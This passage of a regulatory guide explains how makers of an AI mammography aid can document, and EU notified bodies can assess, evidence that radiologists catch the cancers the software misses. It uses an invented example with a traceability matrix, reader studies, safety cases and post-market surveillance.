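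Published research is more useful for planning. The manufacturer of the mammography software can cite the British study as evidence that overlooked cancers are a foreseeable risk even among experienced readers, and use that study's figures to decide how many readers and cancers its own study needs. It can also copy the paired design, preferably with half of the readers starting with the AI. It can use the performance of double reading in MASAI as a standard for comparison, since Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether a device's benefit corresponds to the state of the art.

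The manufacturer has to measure its own software's miss rate, and the catch rate with its own display and intended users. It may also need data from more than one country, because the notified bodies ask for a scientific justification when a manufacturer applies clinical data from one patient group to another. For example, a catch rate measured in a clinic where most women have fatty breasts, in which tumours are easier to see, may not hold where dense breasts are common.

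MDCG says that manufacturers should consider validating clinical performance again at each software release, and should state their reasons in the technical documentation if they do not. One sentence is enough to explain why a change to the colour of a menu needs no new validation. If the update changes which cancers the software outlines, the 30 unmarked cancers in the reader study are no longer the ones that radiologists have to find, and the manufacturer needs at least a smaller study using cancers that the new version misses.

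## Linking and presenting the evidence

The manufacturer of the mammography software has a risk management file, a usability file, software test reports and a reader study, probably written by different teams. An assessor who wants to know whether radiologists catch what the software misses needs information from all four. She can find it without reading everything if the manufacturer provides a traceability matrix, a table that links each risk to its control, the tests of that control and the results.

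### One complete row

The first reader study refuted the claim that radiologists find 60% of unmarked cancers, so the manufacturer has to change the product or the claim. Suppose it changes both. Version 3.0 hides its outlines until the radiologist has saved an opinion. It also reduces the share of visible cancers left unmarked from 10% to 8%, or 48 per 100,000 examinations.

In a second study, 20 radiologists each judge 30 cancers that version 3.0 leaves unmarked. When the software hides its outlines at first, they catch the cancer in 360 of 600 readings (60%). When the outlines are on screen from the start, they catch 41% of the same cancers. With the correlations assumed for the first study, the confidence interval around 60% runs from 50% to 70%, so the manufacturer lowers its claim to 50%. At that rate, 24 of the 48 unmarked cancers would go undetected, which just meets the limit the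 manufacturer set in advance.

The row is set out vertically here to fit the page. All document numbers and dates are invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | C-02: On average, users find at least 50% of the visible cancers that the software has not outlined |
| Risk number | R-017 |
| Hazardous situation | The radiologist reports a visible cancer as normal, and the woman waits untreated for her next screening |
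| Control | Safe design: the software hides its outlines until the radiologist has saved an opinion |
| Design requirement | D-112: No screen, export or second workstation shows an outline before the software has stored an opinion with a name and time |
| Proof of implementation | Software test report T-204, 3 March 2026, section 5.2, page 14: all 38 attempts to see the outlines early failed in version 3.0 |
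| Proof of effectiveness | Reader study S-02, 11 September 2026, section 7.1, page 32: catch rate 60% (interval 50% to 70%), against 41% with outlines on screen from the start |
| Remaining risk | 19 undetected cancers per 100,000 examinations at a catch rate of 60%, and 24 at 50%. The limit is 24 |
| Text in the instructions | Section 4.3: "The software does not outline about 8 in 100 visible cancers. In a study, radiologists overlooked about 4 in 10 of these. Search the whole image before you save your opinion." |
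| Legal requirement | MDR Annex I, sections 4, 5, 8 and 23.4(g); AI Act Article 14(4)(a) and (b) from August 2028 |
| Indicator after sale | Yearly catch rate from reviews of cancers found later, with action below 50%; monthly share of opinions saved within ten seconds, with action above 5% |

Team-NB asks for a design matrix in which the manufacturer traces each requirement back to its source, such as a risk or a regulation, and forward to the protocols, reports and data that verify and validate it. The example's eleven-column layout, which nobody prescribes, adds the claim at one end and the indicator at the other. Without the claim, an assessor cannot tell whether a catch rate of 60% is good enough. The indicator needs a number because Team-NB and IG-NB ask in their questionnaire at which thresholds the manufacturer would consider action necessary, in particular reassessing the balance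 of risk and benefit.

False outlines need their own row. A second control for missed cancers would also get its own row under the same risk number, with its own two proofs.

### The same row with three breaks

Every cell in a row can be filled without the entries linking to one another. In the following version, the manufacturer has changed only three cells. The questions are those Team-NB's guidance would lead an assessor to ask.

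| Column | Broken entry | The assessor's likely question |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "Reader study S-02" | What did you change in the device or its instructions to reduce this risk? |
| Proof of effectiveness | "T-204, all tests passed" | Which record shows that radiologists find more of the unmarked cancers? |
| Remaining risk | "19 per 100,000", from a study of prototype 2.9 | Does version 3.0 miss the same cancers as the prototype, and show its outlines in the same way? |

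The first break is mistaking a test for a control. In Team-NB's hardware example, a manufacturer lists the validation of its sterilisation process as the control for contamination through reuse, but validation is not one of the MDR's risk control options. Similarly, a reader study can measure how many cancers radiologists overlook, but it does not reduce that number.

The second break is an example of Team-NB's complaint that assessors cannot tell records of implementation from records of effectiveness. The confusion often arises because many risk tables have a single column headed "verification", where the manufacturer enters a string such as "T-204, U-03, S-02". The assessor then has to open all three reports to find out what each is for. If S-02 were missing, the cell would still look complete. With separate columns for the two kinds of record, a missing report would leave an empty cell,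 which the manufacturer would notice before the assessor did.

The manufacturer may cite the same report in both columns. For example, a user test might show that the software withheld its outlines from all 15 radiologists, and also how many of them then searched the whole image. The manufacturer should cite a different section in each column, because the first result is not evidence of the second.

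The third break is the hardest to see because the study is real and its figure is correct for the prototype. Team-NB expects manufacturers to justify testing prototypes or earlier generations that do not represent the finished product. A paragraph may be enough for a plastic housing, but for AI software the manufacturer would at least have to run version 3.0 on the study's 30 cancers to see how many it still leaves unmarked. Putting the version number in both proof columns would expose the mismatch.

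### What Team-NB asks of the reports

The MDR requires technical documentation to be clear, organised, readily searchable and unambiguous. Team-NB gives fairly detailed advice on meeting this requirement, most of it written with physical products in mind. The requirement matters more for human oversight than for most subjects because the evidence is spread over so many documents.

Manufacturers should link each protocol and report to its risk number and make their references exact. Team-NB suggests giving the document's number and date together with the section, page or link, and promises a faster assessment in return. "See clinical evaluation report" would be too vague for R-017, because the catch rate might be one line in a long document about overall accuracy.

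Reports must also be complete. Team-NB does not accept abbreviated or partial test reports, or an old verification report that has been repeatedly amended as the device changed. Where a manufacturer has run several studies, Team-NB wants a flow chart or table of them that highlights the one showing the design is good enough. The mammography file should therefore include the first reader study, with its catch rate of 40%, marked as the study that led to the redesign. If the manufacturer left it out and an assessor later learned of it, the assessor would wonder how many other studies the company had run before submitting the best one.

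Team-NB says that manufacturers may not simply exclude outliers and must find a root cause before drawing conclusions, which is awkward when the outlier is a person. Suppose one of the 20 radiologists caught only four of the 30 cancers. If the logs show that her monitor was faulty, the manufacturer can report the result with and without her. If they show nothing unusual, she may just be a careless reader, and her readings have to stay in because some of the product's users will be careless too.

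Protocols should justify the sample size from a standard or from the risk. No standard sets the number of missed cancers for a reader study, so the manufacturer has to justify it from the risk. If the study used ten cancers instead of 30, with the same readers and correlations, a catch rate of 60% would have an interval from about 44% to 76%. At 44%, about 27 cancers per 100,000 examinations would go undetected, three more than the limit allows. This calculation justifies using 30 cancers far better than noting that other studies used similar numbers. Team-NB also asks for the acceptance criteria and confidence intervals in the protocol, and for a link from the report to the raw data.

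Consistent wording is hard to maintain when several teams write the file. If the expert panel judges "visible cancers", the clinical team writes "detectable lesion" and the software team writes "positive finding", the assessor cannot tell whether the three groups counted the same cancers. The catch rate depends on that count, so one document should define the term in full and the others should refer to that definition.

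Team-NB prefers searchable PDF files of no more than 100 megabytes, with bookmarks, and a table of contents in any document of ten pages or more. It also advises keeping each file's name and path together under about 160 characters, because longer ones cause trouble in Windows. Several people at the notified body may work on one file, so the clinical specialist may never open the software tests and the software specialist may not read the reader study.

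### A short oversight summary

Team-NB complains that manufacturers often submit test reports with no executive summary. It wants a brief account of what the manufacturer tested and how, the specifications, the results, any deviations from the protocol and the conclusion, with a reference to each full report. Neither the MDR nor Team-NB asks for such a summary of human oversight. It would still be the most useful page in the file for this purpose, since no single report contains the whole argument. For the missed cancers, it could read:

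> We claim that radiologists who use version 3.0 as instructed find at least half of the visible cancers it does not outline. They search each image before they can see any outline, so the outlines cannot draw their attention away (T-204). In a study of 20 radiologists and 30 such cancers, they found 60%, with an interval from 50% to 70% (S-02). At the lower end of that interval, 24 cancers per 100,000 examinations would go undetected, which is our limit, with no margin. With version 2.4, which showed its outlines from the start, radiologists found 40% (S-01). The study of version 3.0 contained many more cancers than ordinary screening, which may have made the radiologists more alert, and none of them had used the software for more than six weeks. We have no data on radiologists who read fewer than 3,000 mammograms a year, and the instructions exclude them. We will review cancers found later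 at four clinics and will act if the share that radiologists find falls below 50%.

The second paragraph probably helps the application, even though it will worry the sales department. An assessor will think of most of these limits herself, so she will have fewer questions to send if the manufacturer has already named them and explained what it will do about each. Team-NB similarly advises manufacturers with flawed test reports to address the limitations they know of and explain why the results are still relevant.

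### Safety cases

A formal safety case takes the same idea much further. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument starts from one top claim and divides it into smaller ones until a piece of evidence can support each directly. It is often drawn as a tree, with the assumptions written beside the claims that depend on them.

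For the mammography software, the claim that radiologists find half of the unmarked cancers would rest on at least five smaller claims:

- nobody can open the outlines early;
- radiologists really search the image before saving an opinion;
- the 30 cancers in the study resemble those the software misses in clinics;
- the 20 readers resemble the customers;
- users will be as careful after two years as they were in the study.

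The matrix row has cells for only the first two, although the catch rate in clinics depends just as much on the other three. The example summary has a few sentences of doubt about some of those three. In a safety case, the manufacturer would have to give evidence for each or mark it as an assumption.

The best argument for using safety cases here is that no harmonised standard covers human oversight of AI. An assessor cannot simply check that the manufacturer followed a standard, so the manufacturer has to explain why its evidence is enough, which a list of documents does not do. Safety cases also have precedents in health care. The FDA has recommended them for infusion pumps since 2014, after many pumps failed in use, and England's health service requires a clinical safety case from makers of health IT systems.

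The best-known argument against safety cases comes from military aviation. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the work had become a paper exercise which missed serious dangers. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. A device manufacturer with a launch date to meet can have the same bias.

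Safety cases also face more ordinary objections. The MDR does not require one, and its Annex II already prescribes the contents of the technical documentation. Assessors work through numbered requirements, and few may have experience judging an argument tree. Manufacturers would also have to keep the safety case consistent with their other documents at every software update, and inconsistencies already cause delays. The cost would burden small companies most.

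The Nimrod objection also applies to a traceability matrix, since a team that believes its product is safe can fill in cells as thoughtlessly as boxes in a diagram. Either format seems useful only if somebody has tried to show that the claim is wrong. For most detection software, a one-page summary with an honest paragraph on limits should give an assessor most of the benefit of a full safety case. The full case seems worth the effort when a great deal depends on the clinician's check, for example with a class III device whose risk would be unacceptable at a catch rate of zero.

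### One file for device law and the AI Act

When the AI Act's duties begin to apply to medical devices in 2028, the manufacturer must put the information they require in the device's technical file rather than in a second file. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, a high-risk AI system covered by product law has "a single set of technical documentation" with the information that both laws require.

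There is little guidance on how to combine the two. Fimea refers manufacturers to MDCG for practical advice, but MDCG describes the contents only in general terms and does not match one law's items with the other's. A webinar slide by BSI (2025), whose group includes a notified body, lists human oversight, misuse and usability among the points to consider for the file. It also includes the question of whether the risk assessment covers both device and AI aspects.

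The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Article 13* page lists those of the instructions for use. The items that bear on oversight fit the mammography file as follows:

| AI Act item | What it requires | Where the file already has it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, 1(g) and (h) | Basic description of the user interface; instructions for use | User interface specification; instructions |
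| Annex IV, 2(e) | Assessment of the oversight measures needed, including help with interpreting outputs | Partly in the risk management file |
| Annex IV, 2(g) | Test procedures and metrics; test logs; dated and signed reports | Software tests, usability file, reader studies |
| Annex IV, 3 | Capabilities and limits, foreseeable unintended outcomes, oversight measures | Risk management and clinical evaluation reports |
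| Annex IV, 4 | Why the performance metrics are appropriate | Study protocols |
| Annex IV, 5 | Detailed description of the risk management system | Risk management plan and file |
| Annex IV, 9 | System for evaluating performance after sale | Post-market surveillance plan |
| Article 13(3)(b) | Accuracy, known circumstances that may lead to risks, information for interpreting the output | Instructions, including section 4.3 |
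| Article 13(3)(d) | The oversight measures | Instructions, but mostly addressed to the radiologist |
| Article 13(3)(f) | How deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, where relevant | Software specification; probably missing from the instructions |

Most of this can be done with cross-references, but a few items need new writing. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of which oversight measures are *needed*, so a list of those the manufacturer chose is not enough. The manufacturer should explain why it hides the outlines and why it rejected the alternatives, such as a confidence score. If it has worked through the MDR's order of risk controls properly, its notes will already contain the reasons.

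The instructions required by Article 13 are for the deployer, here the clinic. The manufacturer should put the measures that only the clinic can carry out, such as the breaks and the limit of 30 examinations an hour, in a separate section for the clinic's management. Otherwise the people who draw up the rota may never read them.

The catch rate has no obvious place in either list, but it fits under point 2(g) of Annex IV, which covers metrics for compliance with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. Article 13 requires the manufacturer to state the AI system's accuracy, and the software's own sensitivity could satisfy that requirement. The manufacturer can use point 4 of Annex IV to explain why overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for the catch rate.

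Point 7 of Annex IV, which concerns standards, will take more work until there is a harmonised standard for human oversight. The Spanish agency AESIA describes prEN 18229-1, a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, as still under development. Where no harmonised standard has been applied, Annex IV requires a detailed description of the solutions the manufacturer adopted instead, and the oversight summary would be a good start on that description. Some of the mapping may become unnecessary, because the Commission's power to limit requirements under the European Union's 2026 amendment extends to Articles 11 and 13.

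Manufacturers have a reason to prepare these items before 2028. Team-NB already says that files for AI devices must contain evidence of compliance with the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the first of the guidelines' seven headings is human agency and oversight. An expert group wrote the guidelines in 2019 as voluntary advice, so Team-NB is asking for more than the MDR explicitly requires. Team-NB does not specify what evidence would be enough.

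Small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies will be able to provide the Annex IV items on a simplified form, which the European Commission must produce and notified bodies must accept. This may save a small developer some weeks of writing, but the developer will still need the reader study, because the form simplifies only the AI Act's items and doesn't change the MDR's evidence requirements.

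## How assessors examine the file and where it fails

The manufacturer of the mammography software now submits its file for version 3.0 to a notified body. Team-NB's *MDR Certification Process (including Pre-application, Application and Post Application phases)* (2026), a public document agreed by the association's members, describes the steps of the assessment, but assessors' conclusions at each step are confidential.

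### From application to certificate

The manufacturer first describes its company and device so that the notified body can check the risk class and quote a price. It then submits a formal application. The notified body checks that the application is complete, that the product is a medical device, that its designation as a notified body covers such products, and that it has suitable staff available. If it refuses the application, it records the refusal in EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. According to figures from February 2024, most manufacturers took one to three months to go from application to signed contract.

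Before applying, the manufacturer can hold a "structured dialogue" with the notified body, which would be a sensible time to ask who will review the reader study. The manufacturer cannot ask the notified body to design the study, because the MDR forbids notified bodies from selling consultancy to the manufacturers they assess.

Auditors then visit the company, and if necessary its suppliers, to examine the quality management system. They look at procedures more than at any one product's results. An auditor might ask how the company decides whether a software update needs a new user test, and then check the records of the last three updates. If the only reason recorded for skipping the test in all three is "interface unchanged", the weakness affects every product the company makes. If the auditors find a major non-conformity, the company would typically have to correct it, and the notified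 body would have to verify the correction in a further audit, before the auditors could recommend certification.

The notified body also assesses technical documentation, but only samples it for class IIb software like the mammography product. Suppose the company also sells software for lung nodules and fractures, and all three products belong to the same device group. The notified body may choose the fracture software as the representative device. The certificate would then cover the mammography software before any assessor had opened its reader study. The notified body assesses further files from the certified groups each year, so it may not get to the study until much later. Team-NB's *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026) suggests tying the frequency of sampling and audits to risk. Under such a scheme, notified bodies would have good reason to give early attention to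 the files of devices whose users have to catch fatal errors.

If the notified body samples the mammography software, its experts write one report on the technical documentation and another on the clinical evaluation. They may record gaps as non-conformities, which the manufacturer has to answer with a plan and, where necessary, new evidence.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) will limit how long assessments take. The limits apply from 25 February 2027, except to assessments for which the manufacturer and notified body signed an agreement before that date.

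| Stage | Maximum duration | How often the notified body may stop the clock for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Application review and contract | 30 days | Once |
| Quality system audit | 120 days | Four times, and twice more for each additional site |
| Assessment of a device's file | 90 days | Four times |
| Decision and certificate | 20 days | Once, to check the certificate's details |

The audit and the file assessment normally run in parallel, so the procedure may take up to 170 days, not counting time when the clock is stopped. According to IPN's *EU draft rules on Annex VII*, Team-NB welcomed the draft's aim but warned of unintended effects on quality, capacity and cost.

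For evidence on oversight, the limit on the number of stops may matter more than the limit on days. The manufacturer and the notified body can agree on a stop long enough for a new reader study, but an assessor who first notices at the fourth stop that the file contains no catch rate will have no further stop in which to question the result. She would do better to ask about the catch rate in the first round. A notified body is not allowed to refuse a certificate merely because the time or the stops have run out.

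When the experts have finished, staff who took no part in the assessment check that the reports are complete and that no unresolved non-conformity prevents certification. The notified body then issues or refuses the certificate, which is valid for up to five years. It can attach conditions or set dates for reviewing updated clinical data. Under Article 56 of the MDR, it can also restrict the intended purpose to certain patient groups or require a follow-up study.

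The lower end of version 3.0's confidence interval only just meets the limit, so the notified body might reasonably require the first yearly catch rate from the four clinics by a fixed date. Such a condition makes sense when the manufacturer has measured the rate but it might not last. If nobody has measured the rate, patients would bear a risk of unknown size until the data arrived.

### Who reads the oversight evidence

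Team-NB's examples of experts who may assess a file include a clinician, a statistician and a software expert. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention a usability specialist. In some notified bodies, the software expert may well be the person who reads the usability file.

If the manufacturer had submitted version 2.4, which showed its outlines from the start, the software expert would have found that the outlines appeared correctly and the dismiss button worked. Whoever read the usability file might have found that 15 radiologists completed every task and understood the warnings. The clinician would have found that radiologists detected almost 90% of visible cancers with the software and 80% without it. These findings are all true and favourable, but none of them shows that radiologists overlooked 60% of the cancers the software left unmarked, or 36 missed cancers per 100,000 examinations.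 The final reviewer would have seen complete reports with no open non-conformities.

This is an inference from how notified bodies divide the work, since nobody outside them can check how often it happens. Team-NB's publications make it more plausible because they place oversight in different parts of the file. *The designation of notified bodies under the upcoming Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists oversight among the aspects of safety that manufacturers must demonstrate with clinical data. The 2024 questionnaire places the question about blind trust under usability validation, and the 2026 guidance on technical documentation places human oversight under product verification and validation.

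A notified body could close the gap by making one assessor responsible for every risk control that depends on a person. The manufacturer can help by giving its one-page oversight summary to all the assessors, including the statistician, who is probably the assessor most likely to ask what the 60% figure is a percentage of.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Neither the MDR nor Team-NB ranks the kinds of evidence for an oversight claim. The order below is inferred from published guidance, mainly Team-NB's objection to untested warnings, the notified bodies' question about blind trust, MDCG's requirements for clinical performance and the FDA's caution about small user tests.

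| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion that a clinician reviews the output | Who is responsible | Whether she looks for errors | The manufacturer does not count her check as a risk control |
| Warning | What the manufacturer told users | Whether they read it | The risk is acceptable even if everyone ignores the warning, and no better control is practicable |
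| Tested warning | Whether users understand the warning and act on it | Whether they notice errors that nothing points to | Users only have to take a simple step, such as asking about a lump |
| Usability test with seeded errors | Whether and why some users overlook errors | How often they do | The risk is acceptable even at a catch rate of zero |
| Reader study | The catch rate under study conditions, with its uncertainty | Whether the rate holds in clinics and lasts | The risk is acceptable only above a certain catch rate, and the study resembles practice |
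| Data from use | The catch rate in practice, if someone looks for missed errors | Errors that nobody ever discovers | The manufacturer has to confirm that an earlier result still holds |

The amount of evidence needed depends on how much the manufacturer relies on the user to catch errors. For example, software might measure the length of a kidney on an ultrasound image and draw the line it measured. A wrong line is usually easy to see. If the worst likely result of overlooking one is a repeat scan, a usability test that includes a few badly placed lines would probably be enough, and demanding a study with 20 readers would be unreasonable.

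Evidence higher in the table isn't always stronger. A manufacturer may report two years of sales without a complaint about missed cancers, but radiologists can't report misses they haven't noticed. A user test with a single seeded error would give an assessor better evidence. A usability test is also still needed alongside a reader study. The reader study might show that radiologists miss 40% of the unmarked cancers, but not that a green counter on the screen is the reason.

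### Questions an assessor may ask

The closest public source to a notified body's deficiency letters is the questionnaire by Team-NB and IG-NB. It was still current in June 2026, according to a list of position papers from Team-NB (2026), in a version dated December 2024. The promised revision for the AI Act had therefore not yet replaced it. Adapted to the mammography software, its questions might include these:

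- Do radiologists blindly trust the software, or do they check its results?
- What are the risks if people other than your specified users read with it?
- Does the clinical benefit outweigh the added risks of AI, compared with conventional methods?
- What are the risks when an output does not meet your quality criteria?
- Why did you not use a simpler model that is easier to interpret?

A weak reply to the question about blind trust would be:

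> The instructions for use require radiologists to check every image. All 15 participants in our user test confirmed that they would do so.

The manufacturer has reported what radiologists promised, when the assessor wanted to know what they did. With further invented results, a strong reply could read:

> In user test U-05, 15 radiologists each read 120 examinations after using version 3.0 for three weeks. One examination contained a visible cancer that the software had not outlined. The radiologists did not know that we had planted errors. Ten found the cancer. Three of the five who missed it had saved their opinion within ten seconds, so we will monitor how quickly radiologists save their opinions in clinics. The test was too small to measure a catch rate. In reader study S-02, radiologists found 60% of such cancers, with an interval from 50% to 70%.

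This reply will probably lead to another question, such as why the software accepts an opinion after ten seconds at all, but the assessor and the manufacturer are now discussing the design's actual weakness.

To the question about other users, the manufacturer might be tempted to reply:

> Radiologists who read fewer than 3,000 screening mammograms a year are outside the intended purpose. The instructions for use exclude them.

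But a clinic with a specialist on sick leave may well ask a generalist to fill in, so this misuse is foreseeable. A stronger reply would estimate the effect:

> We expect some clinics to let generalists cover for absent specialists. If generalists read one examination in ten and found none of the unmarked cancers, about 22 cancers per 100,000 examinations would go undetected, compared with 19 if only specialists read. If generalists read that share and specialists' catch rate were 50%, the lower end of our interval, the figure would be 26, above our limit of 24. The software therefore opens only for radiologists whom the clinic has registered with their yearly number of readings (requirement D-131, test report T-219).

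The calculation starts from the 48 cancers that version 3.0 leaves unmarked. Specialists read nine-tenths of the examinations and miss 40% of the unmarked cancers in them, or about 17. Generalists read the rest and are assumed to miss all of the unmarked cancers in them, or about five. A clinic could still register false numbers, but the manufacturer has replaced a sentence in the instructions with a control that takes some effort to get around.

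### The demand for compliance with the ethics guidelines

In its 2026 guidance on technical documentation, Team-NB demands evidence that AI devices comply with the EU's ethics guidelines, including human agency and oversight. This is a strong demand, since the ethics guidelines are voluntary and Team-NB's guidance is only an interpretation of the MDR. Team-NB also calls its guidance "comprehensive, but not exhaustive", which adds no legal force to the listed demands.

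The best argument for the demand is in Annex VII of the MDR, which requires notified bodies to consider guidance and best practice documents even if the manufacturer does not claim to follow them. An assessor could argue that the ethics guidelines are among these documents. However, having to consider a document does not make compliance with it compulsory. To refuse a certificate, the notified body would still need to identify an MDR requirement that the device does not meet.

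It is easy to find a basis in the MDR for requiring evidence of human oversight. A manufacturer that relies on radiologists to catch errors, but has no evidence that they do, has a problem under the MDR's provisions on risk control and use error, regardless of the ethics guidelines. It is harder to find a basis for "societal and environmental well-being", another of the seven headings. A manufacturer with nothing to submit under that heading would have good grounds to object if an assessor recorded a non-conformity.

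The guidelines do contain some useful material on oversight. They distinguish between a person who can intervene in each decision, one who monitors the system's operation, and one who decides whether and when to use it. They also call for more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight over a system. That principle fits autonomous products such as ChestLink well. The assessment list at the end includes a question about safeguards against over-reliance.

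To meet Team-NB's demand, the manufacturer of the mammography software could put a table of the seven headings in its file and refer, under human oversight, to the row for R-017 and to study S-02. This takes about an hour if the evidence exists, and any missing evidence is immediately obvious. Writing one paragraph under each heading, including a statement that the radiologist remains in control, would also meet the demand on paper but would be worth very little.

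### Differences between notified bodies

The European Commission counted 51 notified bodies designated under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR when it proposed revising device law in December 2025. A manufacturer may worry that the notified body it chose will demand a reader study while a competitor's notified body accepts a warning.

In the recitals to its 2026 regulation, the Commission finds that notified bodies' practices "diverge significantly" and put manufacturers in unequal positions. In RAPS's *Euro Convergence*, a speaker defending the Commission's planned reform of device law calls for common rules because "not everybody can do what they want". But the recitals are about quotations, timelines and the renewal of certificates, so they are not evidence that notified bodies apply different standards to human oversight. The standards probably do differ, since no guidance gives a required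 catch rate.

The notified bodies have issued joint publications, such as the questionnaire and the guidance on technical documentation. These probably make the questions they ask more alike, but do much less to harmonise which answers are good enough.

From 2028, each notified body must publish a yearly report on how long its assessments took and their median cost. Manufacturers will then be able to compare notified bodies on speed and price, but not on how thoroughly they examine evidence. A body that regularly insists on reader studies could look slow and expensive next to one that does not.

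### Expertise

In 2022, Team-NB's members agreed that they needed more technical expertise to assess AI, but argued that they could build it under their existing designations. By April 2025, Team-NB was claiming in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that both notified bodies and manufacturers had "substantial expertise and experience", and it expected the difficulties under the AI Act to be administrative and legal. This is the notified bodies' assessment of themselves, made while they were arguing against a separate new designation.

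Notified bodies do not seem to be short of staff overall. Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, reports that staffing levels fell because there was less work. But assessors of hip implants who have time to spare are of little help with AI software. Experience with AI may not be enough either, because a machine learning engineer may never have run an experiment on people. To judge the evidence on oversight, an assessor has to notice that a user test contained no seeded errors, or that 600 readings by 20 people are not 600 independent observations.

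### Fees paid by the manufacturer

A notified body depends on fees from the companies it assesses, and a company that finds one body too strict can take its next product to another. GMP Publishing's *Team-NB* gives the combined revenue of all notified bodies in 2024 as €475 million. That averages less than €10 million for each of the roughly 50 bodies, so losing a large client could hurt a small body.

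The MDR makes it hard for a manufacturer with no evidence on its users to hide a refusal. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must tell a new one about earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused. Withdrawals and refusals also go into EUDAMED. Authorities supervise the notified bodies and can restrict or withdraw their designation. These rules protect less against the subtler pressure on an assessor who is unsure whether to demand an expensive study and decides not to. Public information doesn't show how common this is.

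### Paper compliance and the use of AI by assessors

Assessors mostly read what the manufacturer has written. The AI Act will give them stronger powers. Team-NB lists access to the training and test data, extra tests by the notified body if the documentation is not clear enough, and, as a last resort, access to the source code. These powers will help assessors check how many cancers the software misses, but not much with how many the radiologists miss, because that cannot be found in the code. To check that, an assessor could ask for the individual readings from the reader study and the logs and interview notes from the user test.

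Notified bodies have also started to use AI to help examine the files. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, reports that TÜV SÜD has an internal system that checks files for completeness and consistency and searches them for references. The lawyer Erik Vollebregt said he could tell when auditors were using AI because their questions became "more polished and also more prolific". More questions are not necessarily better ones. A completeness check can confirm that a cell headed "proof of effectiveness" contains a report number, but this does not establish that the report proves effectiveness.

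An assessor who relies on an AI summary of a file is in much the same position as the radiologist with the outlines. She may check the points in the summary but overlook a missing study that the summary doesn't mention. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD said that humans always have to make the decisions, based on the actual documentation and "not on some summary output". That rule is right, but it is also an oversight claim, and the article has no data on how often assessors catch the system's errors.

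### What outsiders can check

Hospitals, patients and researchers cannot read the technical file, so they depend on what manufacturers publish. For a study published in 2024, researchers searched vendors' websites, scientific papers and EUDAMED for information on 14 CE-marked radiology products in class IIb. They scored the public information on each product against 55 questions about its development, validation, ethical aspects and limits in use. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Vendors published particularly little about training data and about the patients and settings for which a product was less suitable. Hospitals need to know those patients and settings to tell their radiologists where to expect errors.

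Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands counted 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology in 2020 and 173 in 2023. The share with at least one peer-reviewed paper rose from 36% to 66%. But in 2023 only 31% had a study of anything beyond technical performance and diagnostic accuracy, such as the effect on clinicians' decisions or on patients, and fewer than half of the papers were independent of the vendor. Many products have come onto the market since then, so these shares may have changed.

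Notified bodies can fairly reply to such studies that the file contains much more than the public sees. The MDR does not require manufacturers to publish their reader studies, so a product with no published paper may have excellent evidence in its file. But because the file is secret, notified bodies cannot show that they demanded such evidence.

There also seems to be little reason to keep every result secret. Competitors could learn a good deal from the mammography software's architecture or training data, but little from the fact that radiologists overlook about four in ten of the cancers the software leaves unmarked. The manufacturer already gives customers that figure in the instructions for use and could also publish it on its website.

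### Designation under the AI Act

For several years, the notified bodies hoped to assess devices under the AI Act without a second full designation. They proposed that authorities extend their existing designations, for example by adding the AI Act's requirements to the codes that define which kinds of software a body may assess. They argued that this would be faster and that the authorities would examine them no less strictly. In October 2025, Team-NB warned that a shortage of bodies able to assess AI devices could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*).

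After the political agreement of May 2026, Team-NB conceded in *Artificial intelligence* that a new designation might be unavoidable. It expected designation procedures could begin only after the EU and the member states had adopted the necessary implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years for authorities to designate the notified bodies and for those bodies to assess the devices.

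The European Union acknowledges in the amendment that member states have been late to set up their conformity assessment systems. The combined application for both designations should save some time, and the European Commission plans guidelines on the designation procedure and the competences that notified bodies need. If these guidelines cover only knowledge of AI and the law, a notified body could be designated without employing anyone who can judge a reader study.

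A manufacturer choosing a notified body now should ask whether and when it intends to apply for designation under the AI Act. If the body does not obtain designation in time, the exemption for existing models would still cover the manufacturer's current version. But the manufacturer would have to find another notified body, or wait, before releasing a substantially redesigned version, even one meant to help radiologists catch more of the software's errors.

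## Checking oversight after the device is in use

Suppose the notified body certifies version 3.0 of the mammography software. In the reader study, radiologists found 60% of the cancers that the software left unmarked, but no radiologist had used it for more than six weeks. Two years later, the radiologists, the pace of their work and the software may all have changed.

### Why the evidence ages

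New users are often wary. In interviews for *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, clinicians at a Kenyan health care provider said they had at first feared that an AI decision tool would replace them and doubted that it would help. Their trust grew with training, support from colleagues and improvements to the tool. Greater trust isn't a problem in itself, but the rate at which sceptical users catch a device's errors may not hold once they trust it.

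This change probably affects missed cancers the most. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, theorizes that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, and that they are more reassured the more they trust the system. It did not measure this effect.

Staff and working conditions change too. Radiologists who attended the launch training leave, and their successors learn from colleagues. A clinic may fill the time it saves with more examinations. Long use may weaken unaided skill, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. Each update can also change which cancers the software misses.

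### What notified bodies ask of the surveillance plan

The MDR requires a plan for post-market surveillance, in which the manufacturer collects and acts on data about the device in use. In their questionnaire, Team-NB and IG-NB ask about the thresholds for action and how the manufacturer collects information on "(adverse) behavioural changes or (predictable) misuse". They do not specify whose behaviour they mean, but the mention of misuse suggests users. For the mammography software, a behavioural change might be radiologists saving "normal" after a few seconds. A generalist reading mammograms under a specialist's login would be foreseeable misuse.

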